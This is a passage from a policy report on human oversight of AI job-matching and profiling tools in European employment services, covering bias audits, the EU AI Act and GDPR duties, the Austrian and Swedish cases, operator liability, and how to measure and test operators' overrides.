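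Galdón-Clavell measures the shortlists against a standard of equal treatment and finds that they fall short. Kaya and Bogers compare the recruiters' choices with the model's and find that the recruiters do better. The Barcelona analysts might also have improved on what the platform would have produced alone, but the audit could not test this because its data do not separate the platform's effect from the analysts'. The Jobindex logs, by contrast, recorded which candidates the model recommended and which ones the recruiter viewed, opened and contacted.

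The search process may also explain some of the difference. Jobindex recruiters who checked the recommendations had two sources of candidates, a model that compared texts and a keyword search, so a person missed by one could still appear in the other. A Barcelona analyst could search again, but on the same platform and probably with similar words. If a search for *administrativo* missed the woman who wrote *administrativa*, repeating it with a wider salary range would miss her too.

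Jobindex also hid candidates' gender and date of birth from its recruiters in the search results, since these details could have led to discrimination. Barcelona's analysts could filter by sex and age. Kaya and Bogers did not test the effect of hiding these details. The model's recommendations favoured men anyway, and hiding gender from a reviewer does not correct a list that is already unbalanced.

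Balancing the list does not always correct bias in the reviewer's choice either. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which people chose from lists already balanced between women and men. The balance reduced gender bias for some professions, but the bias persisted for others where people had strong preferences. Kaya and Bogers also cite research on recruitment platforms in which people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4–19% fewer contact messages than others. An operator who searches again can therefore find someone the software missed, but can also pass over that person.

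Even a good second search cannot find someone who isn't in the database. If people over 55 never registered with Barcelona Activa, changing the keywords would not have put them on a shortlist. The agency's 2026 terms allow staff to search other candidate databases when necessary, which could reach some of these people, but an analyst who already has enough plausible candidates has little reason to do so.

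## What European law requires of the human reviewer

TalentClue's vendor did not have to tell Barcelona Activa how its search orders candidates, and the agency's analysts kept no record of their filters. EU law will require more of vendors and agencies when a tool counts as high-risk, but not before December 2027. Until then, the most important rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which a score can count as an automated decision even if a member of staff makes the final decision.

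### When a matching tool is high-risk

Annex III of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists high-risk uses of AI, and two entries matter to job centres. The employment entry covers AI systems intended to recruit or select people, for example by targeting job adverts, filtering applications or evaluating candidates. The public-services entry covers systems that authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them.

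Ranking candidates for an employer falls under the employment entry. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines from May 2026, lists job-matching tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates among the high-risk examples. The guidelines, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classify a system by the purpose that its provider, usually the developer, intends for it. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category.

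The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk. To qualify, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, even if the provider argues that its ranked list only prepares for the operator's choice. In law, profiling covers any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including their likely performance at work, their interests or their location, and not only predictions of their chance of finding work.

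Almost any tool that scores a person against a vacancy does this. Villafranca's readiness score, which supposedly predicts success at work, is a clear example. The exemption might still cover software that converts CVs into a standard format, but not if that software feeds a ranking tool in the same system. The European Commission would assess such combinations as a whole, to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a product into modules.

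Some tools may fall outside the Act altogether because they are not AI systems. The Act's recitals exclude software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A plain keyword search would probably be excluded, and so might a weighted average whose weights staff chose by hand. Barcelona Activa cannot tell whether TalentClue is an AI system without knowing how its search works.

### The doubtful case of vacancy suggestions

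The Act is less clear on whether a tool that only suggests vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk. Such a tool could be read as a search aid that falls outside the employment entry, because it selects jobs rather than people and no employer uses it to reject anyone.

The mention of targeted job adverts suggests that a tool recommending vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk, because a tool that decides which ten vacancies a jobseeker sees also decides which employers' adverts reach them. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, another law firm's summary, reports that the Commission treats targeted job advertising as presumptively high-risk. A list that leaves out better-paid jobs can also hold back someone's career, as a badly targeted advert can. An agency would be prudent to treat such a tool as high-risk. There is little doubt that it is high-risk if the same engine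 also ranks candidates for employers, as Flanders' Jobnet did.

The public-services entry is a weaker basis, because suggesting a job does not decide anyone's eligibility. But some suggestions are compulsory. In Sweden, jobseekers must apply for any vacancy the employment service formally assigns them, according to *Arbetsförmedlingens arbete med platsanvisningar och platsförslag* (2025), a report by the country's unemployment insurance inspectorate (IAF). If software chose these vacancies, its output could start a process that ends in a benefit sanction. The entry more clearly covers a tool that helps judge whether a refusal justifies a sanction. It may also cover Sweden's profiling tool, which helps decide who joins a support programme, if such a programme counts as an essential service.

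### What Article 14 requires staff to be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists five abilities that the design must give the people in charge of oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances.

The first is to understand the system's capacities and limits and to monitor it for anomalies. On the Villafranca screen, this would mean telling operators that the software measures distance in a straight line and compares the wording of exclusions. The Act does not expressly require the screen to show the excluded pool, but an operator could hardly detect the removal of the furniture wholesaler without seeing that pool.

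Staff must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This requirement is modest because it concerns only awareness. A provider could point to a warning on the screen and a page in the manual as evidence of compliance. The agency would have to find out for itself whether its operators catch mistakes.

The third ability is to interpret the output correctly, with the help of any available explanation tools. The Maastricht participants were satisfied even with random explanations, so a reviewer's satisfaction with an explanation doesn't show that they have interpreted the output correctly. Sweden's old tool gave caseworkers only a category, with no score or cutoff, which would have made this requirement hard to meet.

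Fourth, staff must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The screen therefore needs a working override, and the agency must let operators use it. The Swedish rule that a committee had to approve certain overrides is hard to reconcile with this requirement, since the caseworker could not reverse the output alone. The Polish rule that counsellors had to type a reason seems to have discouraged them from disagreeing, but it would probably be acceptable because Article 14 does not limit how much effort an override may take.

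The last ability is to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. For a ranked list of jobs, this would presumably mean turning off the ranking and going back to an ordinary search, for example if staff discover that a faulty update has hidden every part-time job. A single operator should not be able to halt a national service, so the agency needs a manager with that authority and a way for operators to reach that manager quickly.

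Zappalà (2026), in *Sorveglianza umana e diligenza nel controllo dell'algoritmo*, argues that these abilities are primarily things the organisation must make possible, rather than tasks for the operator. This seems right, because the article covers how the system is provided to the deployer, the organisation that uses it, and sets no duties for individual staff.

### What the agency must do

Most of the deployer's duties are in Article 26. For a public employment service, they would work roughly as follows.

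| Duty under Article 26 | What it means for a job centre |
|---|---|
| Use the system according to the provider's instructions | A tool sold for suggesting vacancies should not decide sanctions |
| Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | An operator who needs a manager's signature to disagree may lack the authority |
| Keep input data relevant and representative, where the agency controls it | Someone must correct incomplete files, such as one without a forklift certificate |
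| Monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider if it poses a risk | Someone must look for patterns in errors and complaints |
| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | A jobseeker who complains after a year may find no record |
| Tell people that the system helps make decisions about them | A jobseeker learns that software produced the ranking |

Public bodies must also register their use of high-risk systems, and Article 27 requires them to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must describe how human oversight will work.

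An agency can do little of this without information from the vendor, as Galdón-Clavell argues in the case of Barcelona Activa. Article 13 would require the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. It does not clearly entitle the agency to know the weights in a formula.

The Act requires logs of system events so that people can trace how the system worked, but it does not expressly require the logs to include the operator's reason for accepting or rejecting a match. A service could therefore comply without keeping a full decision log.

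Article 26 also doesn't specify how much time reviewers must have. Zappalà contrasts it with the EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which requires companies that organise work through apps and websites to provide enough staff for effective oversight. The AI Act requires only "necessary support". An agency that allowed five minutes for each review might claim to meet that standard, though the claim would be weak if operators could not check anything in that time.

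### The jobseeker's right to an explanation

When an agency bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, Article 86 gives the person affected a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A list of SHAP values would not be enough, because it leaves out what the operator did. The Swedish letters that Berman studied would probably also fall short, because they included a few factors but not the thresholds that helped determine the result.

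The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A benefit sanction would clearly have such effects. Exclusion from an employer's shortlist might, but ranking a vacancy ninth on a list of suggestions probably would not. To use the right, a jobseeker must also know that a decision was made, and people left off a shortlist often don't.

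### What applies before December 2027

The duties for the high-risk systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. The European Parliament's official summary of its June vote, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

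The law itself, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national supervision. Older tools may have even longer, since the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring existing systems into line, unless the provider significantly changed the design sooner. It is less certain when jobseekers can rely on Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties but depends on the same classification.

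Parts of the Act already apply, including its bans on certain practices and a duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI. The amendment weakened that duty. Agencies originally had to ensure that staff had sufficient knowledge, and now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

Another change could make audits easier. The European Parliament and Council extended to deployers a permission to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. An agency could use this permission to check whether a tool disadvantages people of a particular ethnic origin or with a health condition. It does not need the permission to check for bias by sex or age, because the GDPR does not class either as sensitive data.

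National courts can also require human control before 2027. Zappalà cites two Italian regional court rulings from 2026, one on public recruitment competitions and one on public contracts. In both, the court used human oversight as a principle for judging administrative decisions, although the events took place before the AI Act fully applied.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

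For years, an organisation could argue that Article 22 did not apply if an employee made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this argument much harder to make in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, treated the weights it used as a trade secret, and said that its clients made the decisions.

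The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise people would have no effective protection. The agency would not have to explain its score because it had not refused the loan, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, whereas an employment service often runs the software and employs the operator. The reasoning still applies fairly well, because an operator who accepts nearly every result is much like a lender who refuses nearly everyone with a low score. It is much more likely to cover the Polish tool, whose profiles counsellors almost never changed and which had one profile that excluded people from regular support, than the Swiss tool, whose predictions caseworkers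 mostly ignored.

The decision must also have a significant effect. Suggesting the wrong vacancy to Paolo probably wouldn't meet this condition, because he could apply for others. Shortlists come closer to meeting it, and the GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision. The filters may be the part of the process most open to legal challenge, because nobody reviews the people they remove. But if an analyst chose the filters herself, an agency could reasonably argue that a person made the decision.

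### Austria's employment-service algorithm

An Austrian case shows how courts might apply this test to an employment service. The service, AMS, developed a profiling model that placed jobseekers in three groups. People in group A had more than a 66% chance of at least 90 days' work within seven months. People in group C had less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days' work within two years, and everyone else was in group B. AMS planned to concentrate its more expensive support on group B and send people in group C to a separate, cheaper form of help.

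The inputs included gender and care obligations, as Galdón-Clavell notes. In a version of the formula that the developers published in 2018, being a woman lowered the underlying score, s, by 0.14. Care obligations lowered it by a further 0.15, but only for women, and being 50 or older lowered it by 0.70. The model turned the score into a probability:

chance of work = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s))

A man with a score of 0.71 would have a 67% chance and belong in group A. A woman with the same record would have a score of 0.57 and a 64% chance, which would put her in group B. At this boundary, the difference could give her access to more support. With a similar deduction near the lower boundary, she could fall into group C and lose that support.

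AMS gave counsellors the final say over a person's group. But in August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021, because it saw no adequate legal basis for the profiling. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020, partly because counsellors, not the software, would make the decisions.

The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment in December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling. It held that calculating a person's prospects could itself be an automated decision if the result largely determined how counsellors grouped people. The lower court had not established whether it did, so the Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back to it. The ruling did not decide whether the system was lawful, and the planned national launch had not gone ahead.

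Under the ruling, a court has to consider both counsellors' formal powers and how much they rely on the result. Their reliance is difficult to establish before a launch. An agency can tell counsellors to think for themselves, but only data from a pilot would show how often they changed a person's group, and the Polish figures are a reason not to assume that they would.

### Sweden's inspection of its profiling tool

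Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, is now examining the same issue in a tool used daily. On 5 November 2026 it announced an inspection of the software that helps caseworkers decide who joins Prepare and Match, the support programme whose decision letters Berman studied. Tips and media coverage prompted the inspection, according to Lund's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI* (2026). *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026), an article in the trade union magazine Kollega, says the newspaper Aftonbladet had reported that jobseekers were not told about the profiling, that caseworkers did not know how the tool worked, and that lawyers had resigned in protest. IMY has yet to rule on these allegations.

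IMY is asking whether the tool is lawful and necessary, how it works, whether it makes automated decisions, and whether jobseekers know how the service uses their data. Kollega reported that six IMY staff would begin with a full-day meeting at the service on 24 November. *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas* (Wallenrud, 2026) describes a plan for a live demonstration, with technicians, lawyers and managers available for questions, and online interviews with caseworkers in the following weeks. The interviews are a sensible addition to managers' descriptions of the rules, because caseworkers know whether they follow the tool. IMY had announced no result by early December.

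Rambjer's data from 2022 suggest that whether a decision counts as automated could depend on what the tool recommended. Caseworkers often rejected recommendations of job search assistance, so they exercised judgement there. But they gave this assistance to none of the people for whom the software had not recommended it, because doing so required a committee's approval. Many of these people may not have needed or wanted it, but for anyone who did, the software's output was in practice close to final. The service has since replaced the model and dropped the approval rule, so IMY will need newer figures.

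If IMY finds that the tool makes automated decisions, the service will need a law that authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. Kollega lists disability among the tool's inputs, which could cause a further problem because Article 22 restricts automated decisions based on health data even more tightly.

Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that, after IMY intervened, Sweden's social insurance agency stopped using a model that selected people for benefit fraud investigations. That model served a different purpose, so the case is weak evidence of how IMY will judge this one.

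### Who is liable when supervision fails

Once oversight becomes part of an operator's job, her employer may hold her responsible for doing it badly. In Italy, she could face disciplinary action or, if she is a public employee, liability for financial losses. AgID, the country's digital agency, has attached a model code of conduct to its draft guidelines on AI in public administration. The code would require staff to understand the tools they use, know about the risk of bias and continually check the output.

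There is a case for such a duty. Public employees already have to work with care, and an operator who approved every list without opening it would be neglecting her job. If no individual had to answer for that neglect, human review could become a formality.

Zappalà objects that nobody has yet defined what careful supervision of an algorithm involves. Doctors and engineers can point to established professional standards, but operators have no standards for how many matches to check, which anomalies to recognise or when to reject a result. A court would have to decide afterwards whether the operator had been careful enough, already knowing that the recommendation was wrong. The less anyone understands the software, the easier it is to say that the operator should have been more critical. Staff may respond by accepting every recommendation, because they don't know when they are allowed to disagree.

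Zappalà therefore argues that an employee can be liable only after the employer has shown that it did everything feasible to make supervision effective, including training, clear procedures and suitable tools. This puts the burden on those who chose the system, as Green also wants. But this is one scholar's reading of the law, and "everything feasible" is a demanding standard. Taken literally, it could protect even the operator who never opened the lists, if her training had been slightly inadequate. A court could avoid this by asking whether the employer's failure contributed to the mistake.

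Operators also need protection when they disagree with a recommendation. The platform work directive forbids companies to dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise overseers for doing their job. A job-centre operator must have the authority to override a recommendation, but the AI Act does not expressly protect her if a manager later penalises her for how often she overrides recommendations.

In Paolo's case, Zappalà's approach would require the agency, rather than the operator, to explain why the invoice clerk job was missing. Before blaming the operator, the agency would have to show that it had told her how the software applies medical exclusions and had given her a way to see the companies the software removed.

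## What operators and agencies need for effective oversight

Paolo's operator could not have noticed the missing invoice clerk job without a way to see which companies the software had removed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists access to this kind of information among four conditions for effective oversight, meaning oversight that reduces risk. The person in charge must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and want to do the job properly.

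### The four conditions in a job centre

An operator has the first kind of power, the power to change the outcome, if the jobseeker hears about the vacancy the operator chose, or if the candidate the operator added reaches the employer. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give people influence. An override button would be a pseudo-option if the software had already emailed its own list to the jobseeker. Counsellors in Poland had a real option, though an unattractive one, because they could change the profile by typing a justification.

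The operator also needs to know what the software measures, what it leaves out and what she can do about a mistake. She doesn't need to know how the whole model works. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the AI Act mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. This is a serious omission for job matching, because errors often start with a missing certificate or an old address.

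Self-control includes being able to pay attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander. An operator checking her thirtieth plausible list of job matches that day has a similar problem. The agency could ease it by mixing this work with other tasks.

Conflicting roles can undermine an operator's good intentions without any ill will. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also prevent unfairness. An operator who draws up shortlists has the same two roles, and a target for quick placements adds a third pressure. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, accepts that interface designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly, but suggests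 that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues consider a person who meets the first three conditions morally responsible for the result, though they caution against treating their definition as a legal one. By that standard, Paolo's operator was not responsible for the missing job. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. Operators who cannot change results may likewise stop feeling answerable for them, but the finding is about how people feel and does not show how well they review.

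The four conditions help identify what an operator lacks, but they are less useful for deciding whether she has enough power or knowledge, because Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave those thresholds open. Swedish caseworkers could freely override most recommendations, but their overrides made results slightly worse on average, so an agency also has to measure results.

### What the operator should be able to do

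Eight capabilities would go a long way towards meeting the first two conditions. Researchers have studied only some of them in use.

| Capability | How the operator uses it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and rerun | Adds a missing certificate and gets a new list | In use in Sweden, but with no estimate of whether corrections help |
| See exclusions | Opens vacancies or profiles that a filter removed | Proposed only |
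| Search outside the list | Looks for other vacancies or people | Jobindex recruiters found a more even mix of women and men this way; not a randomised test |
| See uncertainty | Learns which estimates are unreliable | Mixed results in other fields; untested in job matching |
| Override with a short reason | Chooses differently and notes why | Studied in Sweden, where the average override did not help |
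| Equal effort | Accepts or rejects in the same number of steps | Proposed; Polish and Swiss experience supports it indirectly |
| Escalate | Reports a fault to someone who can fix it | Proposed only |
| Suspend | Has the ranking turned off and uses an ordinary search | The AI Act will require a stop procedure for high-risk tools; untested in job centres |

Corrections work best when they are prompted. Rambjer reports that Swedish jobseekers answered 11 standard questions at their meetings, partly to establish whether they were eligible for a programme. A matching tool could similarly prompt the operator to ask about licences, certificates, transport and working hours. The software should keep the old values so that the agency can tell a correction from a change made only to move a favoured vacancy up the list.

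The software could rerun the search with one filter switched off at a time and show the operator the best vacancies that failed only that filter. For Paolo, the screen might show "Furniture wholesaler: removed because the company description mentions lifting". Showing every excluded vacancy would leave the operator to sort through hundreds of unsuitable ones.

Software can handle uncertain predictions by hiding them, which leaves the person to decide alone, or by showing them with a warning flag. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches for decisions about credit and the risk of reoffending, and prefers the flag under UK discrimination law. Models are often less certain about groups with little data, so hiding predictions could put members of those groups through a different process. Sargeant and colleagues say it is unclear whether flags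 improve decisions. In a job centre, predictions about recent migrants with short local work histories would probably be flagged more often, so the agency should compare flag rates between groups.

The measure of uncertainty matters too. Sargeant and colleagues use entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is:

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when a vacancy has a 50% chance of leading to a job, and falls to 0 as that chance approaches 0 or 100%. This would make it a poor basis for warnings in job matching. A vacancy with a 5% chance has an entropy of 0.29, and one with a 30% chance has an entropy of 0.88. A flag for anything above 0.8 would warn the operator about the second vacancy, even though the jobseeker is more likely to get it. A range such as "30%, but possibly anywhere from 10% to 50%" would be more useful because it indicates how far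 to trust the estimate.

Operators should be able to record a short reason in seconds. Sweden offered eight ready-made reasons, but caseworkers seldom used them. A job centre could start with reasons relevant to job matching, such as transport, health, working hours and the jobseeker's wishes, then add others that operators often write in.

Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after an override may let an error pass if they cannot think of a good explanation for overriding. To make accepting and rejecting equally easy, the screen could preselect neither option and require one tap for either. It could also prompt for a reason after a random sample of acceptances. Operators might always tap the first reason listed, so the agency would need to test for this.

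Operators should escalate faults that will recur, such as the use of straight-line distance. The operator makes her own decision first, then reports the fault to a named person who can change the settings or contact the vendor. That person should have to reply by a fixed date. The agency should decide beforehand what would justify suspending the tool when a fault is too serious to wait. The agency also has to keep the ordinary search working, and let staff practise with it, so that appointments can continue during a suspension.

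### What only the agency can do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes at least three layers of oversight. In the first, people correct single results as they appear. In the second, developers or analysts look for patterns across many results and change the system, the staff's tasks or the organisation. The third enforces legal and contractual duties. An agency has to assign the second and third layers to named people, because an operator in an appointment has neither the data nor the time for them.

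Detecting bias requires data on many applicants. In an example from *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), ten women and ten men apply for a job, and three women and four men get an interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the common warning level of 80%, but interviewing one more woman would make the rates equal, so the shortlist is almost no evidence of bias. If the same rates held for 1,000 women and 1,000 men, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The agency can combine shortlists to look for such gaps, but each operator sees only her own.

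The example also assumes that the tool's provider has set the standard of fairness, and it is unclear whether the agency's reviewers would have to accept that standard. Before signing the contract, an agency can reduce this dependence by setting its own standard and requiring the provider to explain how the filters and ranking work, supply test results for different groups, and announce updates in advance. Barcelona Activa had none of this information about how its platform searched.

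The decision log has to record what the operator saw as well as what she did. It should include the software version, the inputs, the list in its original order, the number of options each filter removed, any settings she changed, and her final choice and the reason for it. Sweden's records had no entry for the final decision.

An agency with legal access to payroll tax records can learn whether people found work and what it paid without relying on employers' replies. Rambjer used such records and counted people as working full-time if they earned at least 75% of the minimum wage agreed for retail. The agency would still have to ask people whether the job suited them and whether they had heard about it from the operator.

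To compare operators fairly, the agency should assign appointments without regard to who the jobseeker is, as Sweden did, and make sure each operator has enough cases. Rambjer included only caseworkers with at least 50 cases under each set of cutoffs.

An operator's choices are also worth comparing with random ones, because her results can look good when most of her jobseekers would have found work anyway. *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (2024) made this comparison for Swiss caseworkers who assigned people to support programmes. Measured by employment in the third year after the programme began, the caseworkers' choices were slightly better than random in one sample and about the same in another.

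### Measuring the quality of overrides

In each of two hypothetical offices, the software makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and operators override 50. Both offices therefore report an override rate of 5%.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that operators fixed | 20 | 40 |
| Good matches that operators spoiled | 30 | 10 |
| Errors after review | 110 | 70 |
| Share of errors caught | 20% | 40% |
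| Share of overrides that were right | 40% | 80% |

In office A, operators overrode 50 recommendations. Of these overrides, 20 corrected existing errors and 30 introduced new ones, so review raised the number of errors from 100 to 110. Overrides reduce the total only if more than half of them are right, and agencies cannot tell whether this is so from the override rate.

Operators in office A have some ability to recognise errors. They override 20% of the wrong recommendations and 3.3% of the good ones (30 of 900), so they are six times as likely to reject a wrong one. But because good recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, the operators spoil 30 good matches and fix only 20 errors. If the software were worse and made 200 errors, operators overriding at the same rates would fix 40 and spoil about 27 good matches, which would lower the total to 187 errors. When an agency installs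 a more accurate tool, overrides that used to reduce errors can therefore start to increase them.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. If the 20 errors that office A fixed had matched people with back injuries to jobs with heavy lifting, while the 30 matches it spoiled meant slightly longer commutes, the overrides would have been worth making.

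A very low override rate can accompany better results. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, studied Swiss officers who place refugees in cantons. The officers followed 97% of the software's recommendations. For about half of the cases, the software had chosen the canton to maximise employment, and for the rest it had drawn one at random within the same quotas. The officers could not tell which recommendations were random. Even if they followed every optimised recommendation, they must have followed about 94% of the random ones.

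Refugees in the optimised group still worked more than those in the comparison group, who worked in 22.3% of months over three years. The difference was 2.2 percentage points. The officers had little reason to object to a random canton, since the normal procedure also follows quotas and ignores job prospects. Their acceptance rate shows that they trusted the system or saw no grounds to disagree, and the gain came from the quality of the recommendations.

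To calculate the figures for offices A and B, an agency must know which recommendations were wrong. It can plant known errors, as in the test proposed for Villafranca. If operators catch 10 of 50, the true detection rate is probably between 11% and 33%. The software must reveal each planted error as soon as the operator has decided, before the jobseeker acts on the recommendation. The test can also train operators, since Sterz and colleagues cite research in which practice with system errors helped people recognise them later.

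Planting errors in the software's recommendations measures only how many errors operators catch, not how often they replace a good match with a worse one. To find such replacements, experienced colleagues could review a random sample of cases without knowing which option the software recommended and which the operator preferred. The agency can also test the filters by hiding a suitable vacancy and checking whether anyone finds it.

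### A limited budget of overrides

If many overrides are wrong, an agency might consider limiting their number. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models how a caseworker would use a limited number of overrides. In each period, a rule gives a single place to the needier of two households. The caseworker can override the rule when the other household would gain more, but has only K overrides for T periods.

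She should use an override when the gain is at least as large as the value of saving it:

threshold = V(periods left − 1, overrides left) − V(periods left − 1, overrides left − 1)

Here V is the best total result she can expect from that point on. For example, an operator might have two decisions left and one override. In each decision, overriding has a 50% chance of gaining nothing, a 25% chance of gaining 2 points and a 25% chance of gaining 10. Saving the override for the last decision is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 3 points on average, so she should use it now for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2.

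The main mathematical result is that multiplying all the gains by the same number doesn't change how often she should override, because the threshold rises in proportion. Only the shape of the distribution matters. She should wait for the rare large gains if most are small and a few are enormous, but use overrides early and routinely if the gains are fairly similar. In one two-period comparison, a distribution with more extreme gains lowered the chance of using the override in the first period from 33% to 28%.

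Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with homelessness placements in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers chose between emergency shelter and scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers had no algorithm and no formal limit on their discretion, so the researchers used a short decision tree to reconstruct the usual pattern of placements. They counted departures from that pattern as overrides, which made up about 21% of placements.

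When more people had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers were less likely to deny it to households that would usually receive it. The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Both patterns fit rationing, but Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that the first fits any theory in which scarcity affects discretion, and that staffing or a different mix of cases could explain the Monday pattern. Some of the overrides may also be mistakes by the decision tree. The data show that discretion varies with the number of available places, but they include no test for a quota.

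The model fits job centres best where operators allocate something scarce, such as places on a training course or an employer's shortlist. It fits vacancy suggestions poorly, because an operator who recommends the ninth vacancy to one jobseeker can usually do the same for the next. If 100 recommendations are wrong and operators can override only 50, even perfect operators would leave 50 errors in place.

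A quota also doesn't address the problem found in Sweden. The model assumes that the caseworker knows how much each override would gain, but the Swedish caseworkers may have misjudged this. If office A had to halve its overrides and their quality stayed the same, it would fix 10 errors and spoil 15 good matches, leaving 105 errors. That is fewer than the 110 it has without a quota, but more than the 100 it would have with no overrides. A quota would reduce errors below 100 only if it led operators to save their overrides for the cases they judged best.

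The model may be more useful for thinking about how operators use their time. An operator who can make only five phone calls a day should not use them on the first five small doubts if a later case might involve a dangerous job. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that tools should help staff judge when to act as well as which cases need attention. A matching tool could do this by marking the few recommendations where a mistake would be most serious.

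### A trial of different interfaces

Researchers have not yet compared job-matching interfaces by whether jobseekers find work. A service could do this by adapting the Swiss refugee trial, in which Bansak and colleagues kept the screen the same and varied the recommendations. The service would instead keep the ranking the same and vary the screen. One group of operators would see a plain list with scores, and another would also see how each score was calculated. A third would see the plain list along with matches the filters narrowly excluded, a range for each estimate and an easy way to search again, and accepting a recommendation would take them as much effort as rejecting it.

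The service should randomly assign each operator one interface for all appointments, rather than randomizing by appointment. Otherwise, an operator who learns from one interface that the software measures distance in a straight line will remember it when she uses a different one. Although she will know which interface she has, the colleagues who judge her decisions should not.

Competition between jobseekers is harder to deal with. Bansak and colleagues gave their two groups separate, identical quotas, so the groups never competed for the same places. Vacancies can't be divided as easily, and a jobseeker who benefits from a better interface may take a job that another participant would have got. The service could give every operator in some towns the same interface and check whether employment rises across each of those towns.

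The trial would use payroll records to measure months in work, pay and job retention. It would judge the quality of review by the share of planted errors that operators catch and the share of their overrides that are right. For fairness, it would compare how often different groups reach shortlists, hear about better-paid vacancies and end up in the excluded pool. Outcomes and fairness were also measured together in a study summarised in Stockholm University's *New Working Paper*. Grimon and Mills randomly gave child-protection workers access to an algorithm, and access reduced both hospital admissions linked to maltreatment and the surveillance of Black children.

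These measures need very different sample sizes. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of errors caught would take about 80 planted errors per interface, or perhaps 160 to allow for differences between operators. Detecting a rise in employment from 45% to 47% would take about 9,700 jobseekers per interface if their outcomes were independent. If every operator saw 100 jobseekers and operators' results differed slightly, that number could double, bringing the total for three interfaces to nearly 60,000 jobseekers and 600 operators. Even a pilot like Villafranca's could manage the planted-error test, so it would make sense to run that first and continue only with interfaces that help operators catch more errors.

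The employment part would also need a long follow-up. In the refugee trial, the two groups' employment rates stayed close for the first year. After three years, 47.7% of the comparison cases included an adult in work, and the share was 5.2 percentage points higher in the optimised group. A job-matching trial might show results sooner, but six months would probably be too short.

Bansak and colleagues registered their main measure before they received the employment data, so they could not choose whichever result looked best. A service running a job-matching trial should do the same, and should decide in advance what it will do if an interface gets more people into work but makes shortlists less balanced.
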